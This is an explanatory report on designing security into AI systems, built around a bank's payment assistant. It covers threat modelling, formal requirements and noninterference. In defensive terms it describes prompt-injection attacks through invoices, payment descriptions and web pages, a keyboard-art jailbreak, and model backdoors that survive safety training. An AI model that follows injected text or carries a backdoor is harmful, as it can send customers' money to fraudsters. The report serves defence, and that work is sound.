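# Cybersecurity by design for AI systems: security requirements, formal verification and the law

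## Security by design and what an AI system adds to it

Security by design means treating security as a requirement from the first design decisions. Before anyone writes code, the designers decide what an attacker must not be able to do, then build the system so that they can show, by test or by proof, that an attacker cannot do it. The common alternative is to ship a working product, wait for someone to find a vulnerability, and patch it. Engineers who design for security assume that attacks will come, so they give each program only the permissions it needs (least privilege) and layer defences so that if one fails, others still protect the system (defence in depth).

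Security by design developed around conventional software, whose behaviour programmers write line by line. It suits artificial intelligence less well. A language model, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, learns its behaviour from examples and treats all its input as text to continue. Both facts matter more once a company connects the model to tools that move money.

### Security, safety and the adversary

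Security engineers usually divide security into three properties. The draft European standard on the subject, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), takes its definitions of them from an older international vocabulary. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people, organisations and programs cannot see information. A stranger who reads a customer's bank balance breaches it. Integrity means that information is accurate and complete. Someone who alters the account number on a payment breaches it. Availability means that authorised users can reach a system and use it when they need it. Someone who floods the bank's servers until nobody can log in is attacking availability.

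All of these can fail without an attacker. A software fault, for example, can misdirect a payment. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly, 2022) distinguishes security from safety using definitions from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Security is freedom from failures caused by an adversary, and safety is freedom from accidents or losses, including financial losses.

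The distinction changes how engineers reason about rare events. If a fault misdirects one transfer in a billion at random, a safety engineer may accept it. An attacker who learns what triggers the fault can trigger it every time, so engineers cannot judge the danger from how often the fault occurs by chance.

Ludvigsen and colleagues also hold that no defence will ever be perfect, so security is more a goal to strive for than a state to reach. Designers can still promise to show that an attacker "cannot" do something if they make each promise relative to a threat model, which is a statement of who may attack, what they can reach and do, and what the designers must protect. A guarantee against a stranger who can send invoices may hold completely and still give no protection against a dishonest employee with the database password.

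### The stages of development

Textbooks describe system development as a series of stages, though real teams return to earlier ones. In the requirements stage, people decide what the system must do and what it must prevent. A bank might require that no transfer leaves an account until the account holder has confirmed it. In the design stage, engineers divide the system into components and decide which of them may communicate with each other. For the bank, they might put the confirmation step in a separate program that nothing else can bypass. Programmers then write the code, and testers try to break it. In operation, staff run the system, watch it for signs of attack and update it.

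Verification checks whether the developers built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether the specification was right. Suppose the bank specifies a confirmation screen that shows the payee's name and the amount. The programmers deliver exactly that, so the system passes verification. A fraudster then opens an account under the name of the customer's plumber, and the customer sees the familiar name and confirms, sending the money to the fraudster. The specification should have included the account number, but checking the code against the specification could not have revealed the omission.

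### A bank's assistant and its data flows

A bank might add an AI assistant to its app that reads customers' messages and invoices and can make transfers. This assistant is an agent, an AI system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. The AI system includes the model, which is the trained network, along with its data, software, tools and interfaces. Most of what a bank can control directly lies outside the model.

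A bank customer uploads an invoice and types a request to pay it. The bank's software assembles one long text for the model. The text starts with the bank's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, followed by the customer's request, the text of the invoice, and records from the bank's databases, such as saved payees and recent transactions. The model produces either a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool, such as a transfer with an account number and an amount filled in. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the result to the text and passes everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a reply.

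The text the model reads comes from several parties. The bank wrote the system prompt, the customer wrote the request, and the sender of the invoice supplied its contents. Each incoming payment also carries a description that the payer chose, so a stranger can put text in front of the model by sending the smallest transfer the bank accepts.

In April 2026, the security company Blue41 published a case showing this on a large European bank's assistant. Its testers sent a target account a cent or two, with carefully written text in the description field. When the account holder asked for recent transactions, the software fetched the description too, and the assistant presented a fake request to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's own app and could cite the customer's real transactions. The bank had filters against such text, but the description looked harmless when read by itself.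 The bank has since fixed the flaw. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI assistants, so it has an interest in raising alarm, but others have reported similar flaws. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a business bank's assistant that was open to attack through uploaded invoices and payment references until a fix in July 2026.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had turned the scenario into a laboratory test two years earlier. It simulates a bank with 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals. One user task is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 test cases. In each case, the attacker's text is somewhere in the data that the agent will read.

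Banks also encounter AI agents that they did not build. By October 2026, they had detected customers' personal agents at work inside accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

### What an attacker can reach

Much of the assistant is ordinary computing and has the usual weaknesses. Ludvigsen and colleagues sort these into five levels: logic or design, software, hardware, system or network, and physical. They wrote about computational law, the automation of legal decisions such as tax assessments, but the levels apply just as well to a bank.

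The decision to give a language model access to the transfer tool belongs to the level of logic or design, and a threat that designers overlook there weakens all the other levels. Software weaknesses include bugs that let an outsider crash the app or corrupt its records. For hardware, Ludvigsen and colleagues point to Spectre, an attack that exploits a feature manufacturers keep because it makes processors much faster. Ludvigsen and colleagues judge the system or network level probably the most severe, because an attacker can break into a neighbouring program and wait there for a route to the real target. Physical attacks range from destroying a server to reading a password over an employee's shoulder. A bank would still have to defend against all these threats even if it solved every problem peculiar to AI.

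The AI system adds targets of its own. In the bank's case an attacker might aim at:

- the training data, such as past customer conversations that the bank used to adapt the model
- pre-trained components, above all the model itself if the bank got it from an outside supplier
- the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves
- the inputs, meaning typed requests and uploaded files
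- the text that the software retrieves while running, such as transaction descriptions
- the tools, especially the one that makes transfers

Some attacks happen before the bank switches the assistant on. In data poisoning, an attacker manipulates a model's training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, gives the example of training sets that consist of lists of web addresses. An attacker buys some of the listed domains and replaces their content. CEN and CENELEC also use the term for false material planted in the documents a finished system looks up.

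In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model or with a component that others will build on. A supplier might offer a model that works well except that it approves any invoice containing a certain phrase. Such a hidden trigger is called a backdoor. Retraining does not reliably remove it. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both later adaptation by the buyer and additional safety training.

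Other attacks target the finished system. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that produces a large and unwanted change in the system's behaviour. Researchers have caused image classifiers to misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. The equivalent for the bank would be a scanned invoice in which a few altered pixels, invisible to the customer, lead the model to read a different amount.

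Confidentiality attacks extract information that should stay secret: the system's training data, weights or system prompt. NIST classifies most of these attacks under "privacy". One variety, membership inference, reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which discloses a diagnosis if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. A simple version measures the model's error on that person's record. Training reduces a model's error on its training examples, so if the error is unusually low, the record was probably among them. Another variety, model extraction, uses many queries to build a copy that performs about as well as the original.

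Prompt injection is an attack that makes a model follow instructions in text it should only read. It is direct when the attacker is the user, for example a customer who types that the fraud department has lifted the transfer limit and that the assistant should go ahead. It is indirect when the attacker places the text in material that the system will process later, as with the payment description in the Blue41 case. The attacker then needs no access to the assistant, and the person harmed has done nothing unusual. Indirect injection has also been found outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency.

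### Behaviour without a line-by-line specification

A programmer who wants the bank to hold every transfer above €5,000 for a second confirmation writes a line of code with that number in it, and a reviewer can compare the line with the requirement. A neural network has no such line, because training adjusts a very large number of weights until the outputs score well on the examples, and the resulting behaviour depends on all the weights together. No one writes a document specifying what the network should do with every possible message either, so verification has little to check against.

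NIST describes a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word, then complied when the attacker drew the word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The two requests mean the same thing, and any sensible specification would treat them alike. But the chatbot's safety training, which had covered the word in its usual form, did not carry over to the drawing.

Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. According to NIST, no comparable security proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. In research on adversarial examples, teams have repeatedly tested defences against weak attacks and published them, only for stronger attacks to break them.

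Some facts about an AI system's behaviour can still be checked. A bank's records show whether money left the account, however obscure the computation that led to it. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore use a short conventional program to inspect the state of the simulated bank after each run and determine whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. They did not use a second language model as the judge because injected text that hijacked the agent might hijack the judge too. This is encouraging for security by design because it suggests writing requirements about what the whole system does, without specifying what happens inside the model. One such requirement, that changes in untrusted text must not change a protected output, has a formal version called noninterference.

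### Instructions and data in one channel

The bank's software may keep the system prompt, the customer's request and the invoice in separate files, but the model receives them as a single continuous stream of text, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains. Developers insert labels to mark which text came from the user and which from a tool, but the labels are part of the same stream. Ye and colleagues found that models rely more on a passage's style than on its label to infer where it came from.

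NIST likens prompt injection to SQL injection, a weakness in older software, because in both cases an attacker uses a channel meant for data to deliver instructions. Many websites pass what a visitor types to a database as part of a command in the language SQL. If the programmer pastes that text directly into the command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. It accepts that they look alike but argues that the remedy for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with blanks in it and then supply the user's text separately as values for the blanks. The database engine never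 interprets those values as commands, whatever they contain, because it handles commands and values separately. A language model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, and has no separate category for data such as an invoice it is given to read. Training the model to favour its instructions, or marking the invoice as data, makes an attack harder but does not make the model process instructions and data separately.

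The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because NIST's point is about the cause of prompt injection, while David C's is about the remedy. David C seems to be right about the remedy so far. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation known for its rankings of software weaknesses, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a June 2026 conference.

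David C suggests that designers think of the model as a "confused deputy", the established name for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges can trick into using them. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C considers a language model inherently confusable, so a bank should plan for an invoice to mislead it eventually. That means using conventional code, which behaves the same way every time, to limit what the assistant can do. If the remaining risk is more than the bank can tolerate, David C advises that the job may not be a good one for a language model.

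## From threats to security requirements

Before a bank can limit what its assistant does, someone has to decide what the assistant must never do and write it down. A security requirement is a checkable statement of what the system must prevent or guarantee under a given threat model. Most other requirements describe something a tester can watch happen, such as the payment of an invoice, but security requirements mostly describe what should not happen, which is harder to test. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains that designers can show a system prevents all unauthorised use only by showing that they have anticipated every possible threat.

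### Design principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about computers that many people share, such as an airline's reservation system. Nobody knew how to build such a system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder drew on experience to collect eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

Least privilege is the rule that each program and user gets only the permissions they need. An assistant that only answers questions about account balances should have no access to the tool that transfers money. This limits the damage from a mistake. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused the privilege.

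Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object for authority. That includes accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when programmers are tempted to skip the check. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of programs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If a customer deletes a payee on Monday, the bank's system should not use a permission stored on Sunday to pay that payee on Tuesday.

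Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a listed condition permits it. This makes programmers' mistakes easier to notice. When a legitimate case is missing from a list of permissions, a customer complains and the bank fixes it, whereas a dangerous transfer missing from a list of prohibitions goes through and perhaps nobody notices.

The other five principles are:

- economy of mechanism: keep the protective part of the system small enough to inspect line by line
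- open design: do not depend on attackers' ignorance of how the system works
- separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys instead of one
- least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share
- psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people routinely use it correctly

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves a careful review, though the reviewers may find nothing wrong. A bank cannot learn from the principles which attacks to expect, so analysts use other techniques for that.

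### Turning the system's purpose around

Requirements analysts often write use cases, which are short accounts of someone using the system to get something done. A misuse case, or abuse case, describes someone using the system to do harm. Starting from the use cases, a few security experts go through each function and brainstorm ways to abuse it. For "a customer uploads an invoice and the assistant pays it", they might write "a fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that replaces the account number". The result is a set of structured descriptions, and a widely used template for them has a section called "capture points", where the analyst notes how the system could prevent or detect the misuse. These notes are often the first draft of a security requirement.

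An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a single goal, which goes at the top. Analysts split the goal into subgoals and mark whether the attacker needs all of them or any one. For the bank, the goal might be to move money out of an account without the customer's consent. One branch is to log in as the customer. Another is to use the assistant, which requires the attacker both to put text in front of the model and to get the resulting transfer past the bank's software. The bank can close off this branch by blocking either step. It can hardly stop strangers from sending text in invoices or one-cent payments, so it should concentrate on blocking the transfer.

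Axel van Lamsweerde, a researcher in requirements engineering, proposed a more systematic version in 2004. Analysts start with a model of the system's goals and negate a security goal to get an "anti-goal", something an attacker might want. They ask who would want it and what that person would need, and they refine the answers until each one is either an action the attacker can take or a weakness in the system. Then they add goals to remove these weaknesses or block these actions. The result is a list of requirements, each traceable to the goal it protects.

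*Deriving Cyber-security Requirements for Cyber Physical Systems* (Laddaga, Robertson and colleagues, 2019) partly automates a similar method for machines such as drones. The designer supplies a model of the machine and a list of invariants, properties that must always hold. One invariant for a small quadcopter is that it stays within a set distance of its planned path. The software assumes that the invariant has been violated and uses fault diagnosis to work out which components could have caused the violation. It then looks for each component in a database of attacks. If an attack fits, the software generates a requirement that the component must withstand it, treats the component as safe and looks for another cause. It stops when only ordinary breakdowns remain or the remaining risk is acceptable. For the quadcopter, the attacks it found included false signals to each of the two navigation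 sensors. An attack that is missing from the database produces no requirement, so whoever builds the database must still anticipate every threat.

### STRIDE

The best-known technique, STRIDE, came out of Microsoft in 1999. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of threat. *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls* pairs each threat with the property it violates, and the examples here apply the threats to the bank.

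| Threat | Property violated | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A stranger logs in as a customer |
| Tampering | Integrity | A fraudster alters the account number of a saved payee |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having approved a transfer, and the bank has no record |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The assistant shows one customer another's balance |
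| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of messages stops the assistant from answering |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | The sender of an invoice causes a transfer that only the customer may order |

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe the method in four steps. The analysts first draw a data-flow diagram, which shows the external entities (the customer, the invoice's sender), the processes (the assistant, the transfer program), the data stores and the data flows between them. They also write down their assumptions, for instance that an attacker can listen in on the network. Most diagrams include trust boundaries, which are lines that separate parts with different levels of privilege.

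Next, the analysts use a fixed table to decide which types of threat apply to each element. External entities can be subject to spoofing and repudiation. Data flows and data stores are subject to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes are subject to all six types. In the third step, the analysts work through a checklist of concrete threats for each combination of element and threat type, and discard those that their assumptions rule out. Finally, they document the remaining threats, often as misuse cases with capture points.

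### Where the techniques fit in development

Long lists of threats need sorting, and SQUARE, a nine-step process from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, covers that work too. Starting from a project's business goals, the people involved agree on definitions, identify the security goals, collect diagrams and scenarios such as attack trees, assess the risks, and choose a technique for eliciting requirements. They then elicit the requirements, sort them by type, rank them and inspect the result.

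Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, which dates from 2004, covers all of development. Its current version has ten practices, including setting security standards, using proven components, reviewing the design, testing, monitoring and training. STRIDE is part of the design review and threat modelling practice, where attack trees also fit. Teams can start using misuse cases, anti-goals and SQUARE earlier, while they are still deciding what the system is for. Testers later check whether the measures resulting from the analysis work.

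Scandariato and colleagues argue that analysts need a rough design before they can find realistic threats, because a system that keeps all its data in one place faces different threats from one that spreads the data out. For example, a bank cannot usefully list the threats to transfers made by its assistant until it has decided whether the assistant may make them. The threats then lead to new requirements, which change the design.

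### How many threats analysts find

Scandariato and colleagues also measured how well people apply STRIDE. Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science analysed an online newspaper publishing system in teams. Of the threats they reported, 19 to 24% were incorrect, and they overlooked 64 to 69% of the threats that experts considered applicable. In the first two years, teams spent an average of 25 hours on the task and found 1.8 correct threats per hour, not counting the time to document them. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats.

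Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 correct threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. The students did not think the method was hard and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Professionals might do better than these novices, but the students had more training in the method than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had at most two hours.

STRIDE seemed to improve the requirements that students wrote. In the third year, four teams wrote requirements both before and after the analysis. Beforehand, all four neglected authentication, even though the assignment explicitly asked for it, and assumed that users would somehow log in. Afterwards, they required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious logins. But they had also had longer to think about the system by then, and a comparison of only four teams is suggestive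 at best.

Comparisons between methods have mostly found small differences. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 students examine a diagram of a home monitoring system by element or by interaction. They found no significant difference in precision or in correct threats per hour, as in the original experiment. An older experiment with 63 students, summarised by Scandariato and colleagues, suggested that attack trees produce more threats than misuse cases, but the experimenters did not check whether the threats were correct.

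Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, split seven industry experts from the automotive sector into two teams. One team followed ordinary STRIDE and ranked threats at the end. The other first identified the most important assets and looked only for threats to those. This second team found twice as many high-priority threats, while the STRIDE team found more medium and low-priority ones and finished early. With only one team per method, the difference could easily come from the people on each team rather than the methods.

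Better diagrams may help more than a different procedure. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants with a richer diagram for connected devices found an average of 69 attack scenarios, against 45 for those with an ordinary data-flow diagram. For harder-to-find scenarios, the averages were 39 and 18. Individual results again varied widely, from 2 to 182 scenarios in the group with the richer diagram.

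None of these experiments measured whether anyone prevented an attack. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues came closer in *The Battle for New York*. They taught 25 staff of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems, a method adapted from military planning. Its users identify the asset on which everything else depends, then work out what could disable it. The staff proposed 147 measures, 64% of them new to the organisation. After 30 days, 20 of the 25 were still using the method in their daily work. Over 120 days, the adopted measures blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led to the repair of three web-server vulnerabilities. The study had no comparison group, so some of these gains might have come from giving staff time to think about security, whatever method they used.

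A list of threats improves protection only if someone acts on it. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations. The practitioners valued threat modelling, partly because it teaches developers to think about attacks, but their organisations rarely made it compulsory. Development teams usually decided what to do with the results, and hired penetration testers later tended to find the problems that teams had left open.

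### Adapting the methods to AI

STRIDE's categories still apply to AI systems, but some cover new events. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) extends tampering to include data poisoning. It also treats jailbreaking, in which a user gets around a model's restrictions through prompts, as the counterpart of elevation of privilege, which on a conventional computer might mean gaining an administrator's rights. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) describes an earlier method, also called STRIDE-AI, that starts from the assets developers create and use at each stage of machine learning, such as datasets and trained models, and examines how each could fail. *ASTRIDE* (2025) presents a platform for modelling threats to agents.

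MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It is a companion to MITRE's ATT&CK, which covers attacks on conventional systems. Analysts can consult ATLAS when they ask what could go wrong, but they still have to work out whether a technique would succeed in their own system and how much damage it would do. In an example from *LLM in the Middle* (2025), the severity score for wasting a model's computing capacity is higher in the second of two settings because the attacker needs no special privileges there.

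*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci et al., 2026) tests threat modelling tools on a practice banking application with 63 deliberate flaws, 10 of them in its AI customer support. Microsoft's tool, which was made for conventional software and derives threats from a fixed library, covered 35 of the 63 flaws and none of the 10 in the AI customer support. The researchers' own tool gives a language model the system's diagrams and lists of threats, including ATLAS. It covered 46 flaws when the diagrams were the only system documentation, and 58, including all 10 AI flaws, with more documentation and two sets of results merged.

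The experiment has the advantage of using flaws that definitely existed, so it did not rely on an expert's list. But Adamov and colleagues did not penalise irrelevant threats, and a tool that produces enough threats will cover almost anything. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six such tools with the work of human novices and experts, and its results were less favourable. The tools did poorly overall and worst on the threats that experts found. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the result may be out of date, but a bank would be unwise to let a tool's list replace its own analysis.

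### Two trials in organisations

Researchers at MIT and the Brazilian digital bank C6 wrote ten questions to guide some of the security decisions that executives make before any analyst draws a diagram. Burnham lists all ten in *This new framework helps companies build secure AI systems*. The questions cover alignment with the organisation's objectives, AI-specific risks, controls, policies, governance, compatibility with existing systems, resources, monitoring, continuous improvement and communication with staff. C6's executives worked through them and identified 19 design considerations. The bank then built a four-part platform that keeps experimental AI separate from the systems that deal with customers.

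That separation is a real design decision, and it is much easier to make early. But C6's chief technology officer co-wrote the framework, and the account includes no figures on attacks or flaws. The questions are also not requirements. "What controls will we implement?" is a good question for a board, but someone would have to make the answer much more specific before a tester could check a system against it.

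A trial shows how that step can go wrong. *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), a UK government guidance document, describes how the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory hired a supplier to analyse security, safety and human factors together for an app that tracks deliveries by military drones. After about a week's work, the supplier had produced, among others, 8 security requirements and 23 on human factors and safety.

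Several requirements were faulty. One required the drone to detect false GPS signals, although only the app was in scope. The advisory recommends passing such requirements on to whoever is responsible for the drone. Another required encryption with AES-256, a specific cipher, "or equivalent". The advisory calls this "solutioneering". Users need confidential messages, and engineers should choose the cipher later, when they know more about the devices.

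It also warns that security measures can work against safety and usability. Encryption that is awkward to use adds to an operator's workload, and people under pressure make mistakes or find ways around it. Similarly, if a bank's assistant asks customers to approve every small step, they will learn to approve without reading, and important approvals will protect them less.

### Three requirements for the bank's assistant

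The bank can now write its own requirements. Its threat model includes strangers who can send invoices and payments with any text they like, and customers who try to see or take what belongs to others. The bank assumes that attackers cannot alter its conventional software or log in as someone else, so other requirements would have to deal with those two threats.

The bank's first goal is that money goes only where the account holder intends. The anti-goal is a transfer that someone else has chosen. On the data-flow diagram, text from an invoice crosses a trust boundary into the assistant, and a transfer request comes out. A stranger can therefore gain the customer's power to order payments, which is elevation of privilege. The bank writes:

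R1: Untrusted text must not choose the payee or amount of a transfer.

Untrusted text means anything written by someone other than the bank or the account holder, including invoices and payment descriptions. Taken literally, R1 seems to forbid the assistant from paying invoices, because the account number and amount come from the invoice. The bank resolves this by having conventional software display the account number and amount, and the customer approves those exact values. This approval is called endorsement, a decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Testers can then hold the customer's approvals fixed and vary the invoice. The payment may fail, but money must never go to a different account or in a different amount.

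The second goal is confidentiality. The assistant reads from databases that hold every customer's records, so the analysts mark information disclosure on the flow from those databases to the model. A customer might persuade the assistant to look up a neighbour, or a programming error might mix up two conversations. If the bank trains the model on past conversations, the model itself becomes a route from one customer to another. The bank writes:

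R2: One customer's data must not reach another.

R2 needs an exception, because a payment necessarily shows the recipient who sent it and the description the sender wrote. The bank should list such exceptions, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. One way to meet the requirement is to apply the principle of least privilege and give the assistant access, during a conversation, only to the logged-in customer's database records. To check that the requirement is met, testers can plant distinctive false records in one account and look for them in another customer's conversations, and reviewers can inspect the access rules.

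The attack tree supplies the last requirement. Its branch through the assistant ends at the software that carries out transfers, but a bank usually has several ways to start one. There are scheduled payments, retries after an outage, and tools for staff. If any of them skips the customer's approval, an attacker will look for a way to use it. The bank applies complete mediation:

R3: Every transfer passes one authorisation check.

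The check confirms that the request comes from someone entitled to use the account and matches what that person approved. If anything is missing, it refuses the request. A single check also gives economy of mechanism, since reviewers have one small program to inspect. They can verify R3 by showing that only this program holds the credentials the payment system accepts. R3 alone would not stop a bad transfer if the check approved everything, but it gives the bank a place to enforce R1.

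Each requirement needs a justification and a validation criterion beside it, as in the template that the *Cyber Security Advisory* trial used. Writing the validation criterion exposes a vague requirement. If the bank had written "the assistant shall resist prompt injection", it would have specified neither an attacker nor what counts as failure. It would be unclear, for example, whether the assistant had failed if injected text made it reply in rhyme. A supplier could try a thousand attacks without success and declare the requirement met, a critic could answer that the next one might work, and the wording would not settle the dispute.

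Adding a number to the requirement would help less than it seems to. "The assistant shall block 99% of the attacks in this test set" is checkable, but attackers can use attacks outside the test set. "The assistant shall use an injection filter" is also checkable, but it prescribes a solution instead of stating the protection needed. The bank in the Blue41 case had filters, and the attack passed through them.

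R1 is also a negative requirement, but a much narrower one. The bank has to compare two values in a transfer with the two that the customer approved, which conventional code can do every time. It does not have to anticipate every phrase that could mislead the model. R1 can still hold even if an injection succeeds and the model tries to pay the attacker.

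## Writing a security requirement as a formal property

R1, R2 and R3 are written in English, so careful readers can disagree about what they forbid. Before a computer can check them, the bank has to restate them as specifications in a notation that allows only one reading. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) divides the work into four stages: determine what security a community needs, express those needs as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model satisfies the requirement. Only the verification is purely mathematical. If the bank makes a mistake at an earlier stage, the proof can be valid even though the system doesn't meet the bank's security needs.

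### Properties of a single run

Engineers can describe a run of a system as a trace, a list of the relevant events in order. For R3 the relevant events are authorisations and transfers. Suppose each payment order has a number n, a payee p and an amount m. A first attempt at R3 is:

> In every trace, if transfer(n, p, m) occurs, then authorise(n, p, m) occurs earlier.

A short program can check this formula against a log without any information about invoices or language models. But the formula allows one authorisation to cover two transfers. Suppose a customer authorises order 17, which pays €80 to a plumber. The connection drops, the bank's software retries, and the plumber gets €80 twice. Both transfers have an earlier authorisation, so the trace passes. The English version, "every transfer passes one authorisation check", was ambiguous on this point. The bank therefore adds a clause that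 no two transfers in a trace have the same order number.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls a requirement of this kind a trace property. A trace property divides traces into permitted and forbidden ones, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are permitted. R3 is also a safety property, meaning that any violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property instead requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the bank sends every authorised transfer. No finite log can prove a breach of that requirement, because the bank might still send the transfer later.

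The usual way to prove a safety property is to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step keeps true. For R3 it could be "every transfer so far matches an earlier authorisation, and no order number appears on two transfers". This is true at the start because no transfers have been made. No transfer occurs when the customer types a message or the model produces text, so the invariant stays true. Only the authorisation program can make a transfer, and it does so only after finding an unused authorisation with the same details and marking it as used. The invariant therefore holds after any number of steps. The argument would fail if another program could also send money. Software tools can check such arguments, as the next section explains.

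### Comparing two runs

R1 cannot be handled this way. Suppose a customer types "pay the plumber" and the assistant sends the money to the plumber's saved account number, which is also the number on the invoice. The log does not show whether the assistant took the number from the saved payees or from the invoice. To find out, the bank has to ask what would have happened with a different invoice.

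Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference makes this question precise. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second group sees. Formally, for any sequence of commands, deleting the first group's commands must not change the output the second group sees. For R2, deleting everything a neighbour did should leave the customer's screen unchanged. The definition also works for integrity. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, only a designated security officer may change permissions, so if anyone else issues the commands for doing so, nobody should see any effect.

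For R1, it is more convenient to replace the untrusted text than to delete it. Let c be the customer's command, and let u and u' be any two untrusted texts. R1 then requires, for every c, u and u':

> payee(c, u) = payee(c, u') and amount(c, u) = amount(c, u')

If the assistant always behaves the same way given the same inputs, one pair of runs can show that it violates R1. For example, it violates R1 if "pay my electricity bill" sends money to the power company with one invoice and to a stranger with another, even if it passes every other test.

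Passing tests prove much less. An assistant that changes the payee only when an invoice contains one particular sentence would pass a million tests if none of them included that sentence. Even if the untrusted text were only a payment description of 140 characters, with 60 possible characters in each position, there would be about 10^249 descriptions to try. If invoices can be any length, the number is infinite, and no finite set of tests can establish R1. The bank needs an argument about how the system works that covers every input.

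Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for the class of properties that includes noninterference. A hyperproperty specifies which systems are acceptable, treating each system as the set of all its possible traces, whereas a trace property specifies which individual traces are acceptable. The requirement that the average response time over all runs be under a second is also a hyperproperty. No single slow run violates it, because faster runs might compensate.

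R1 is a hyperproperty that two finite traces are enough to refute, so engineers can prove it by treating two copies of the system as a single larger system. Both copies receive the same command but different untrusted texts, and R1 becomes the invariant that their payees and amounts agree. Clarkson and Schneider proved that the same approach works for any hyperproperty that a fixed number of finite traces can refute.

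With some other hyperproperties, a programmer can follow a secure design and still produce an insecure program. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a design allows a program to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the design satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A program that always outputs the secret bit follows the design but breaks the policy. This cannot happen with R1, because any two runs of the finished program were already possible under the design.

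Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same invoice can lead to different results in two runs even without interference. A definition for agents therefore has to compare the probabilities of different results. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives such a definition, which also allows untrusted text to affect whether a run finishes. This suits R1 because the bank accepts that a bad invoice may make a payment fail.

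Roughly, two inputs satisfy the definition if turning some failed runs into successful ones could make their results equally probable. Suppose one invoice leads to a payment to the plumber in 60% of runs and to failure in the rest. An invoice that leads to the same payment in 90% of runs is compatible with it. An invoice that leads to a payment to a stranger in 50% of runs is not, because the two payments would together need 110% of runs. The definition is weak when failures are common. Two invoices that each fail in half of their runs would be compatible even if the other half paid the plumber for one invoice and a stranger for the other. Garby and colleagues prove that the difference between the two sets of probabilities is at most the average failure rate, so a bank relying on this guarantee would want failures to be rare.

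### Labels and how they combine

Engineers can track where data came from instead of comparing runs directly. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave each piece of data a label and set rules for where data with that label may go and what happens when data are combined. Two marks, "secret" and "untrusted", give four possible labels.

| Label | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
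| Neither mark | The bank's published fees |
| Secret | A customer's balance |
| Untrusted | A supplier's public web page |
| Secret and untrusted | The description on an incoming payment |

When a program combines data, the result gets every mark its inputs had. If the assistant writes a paragraph comparing the customer's balance with prices on the supplier's web page, the paragraph is both secret and untrusted. Its label is the join of the original two. Data may move only to a place whose label includes all of the data's marks. The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join, so there is always a label for combined data.

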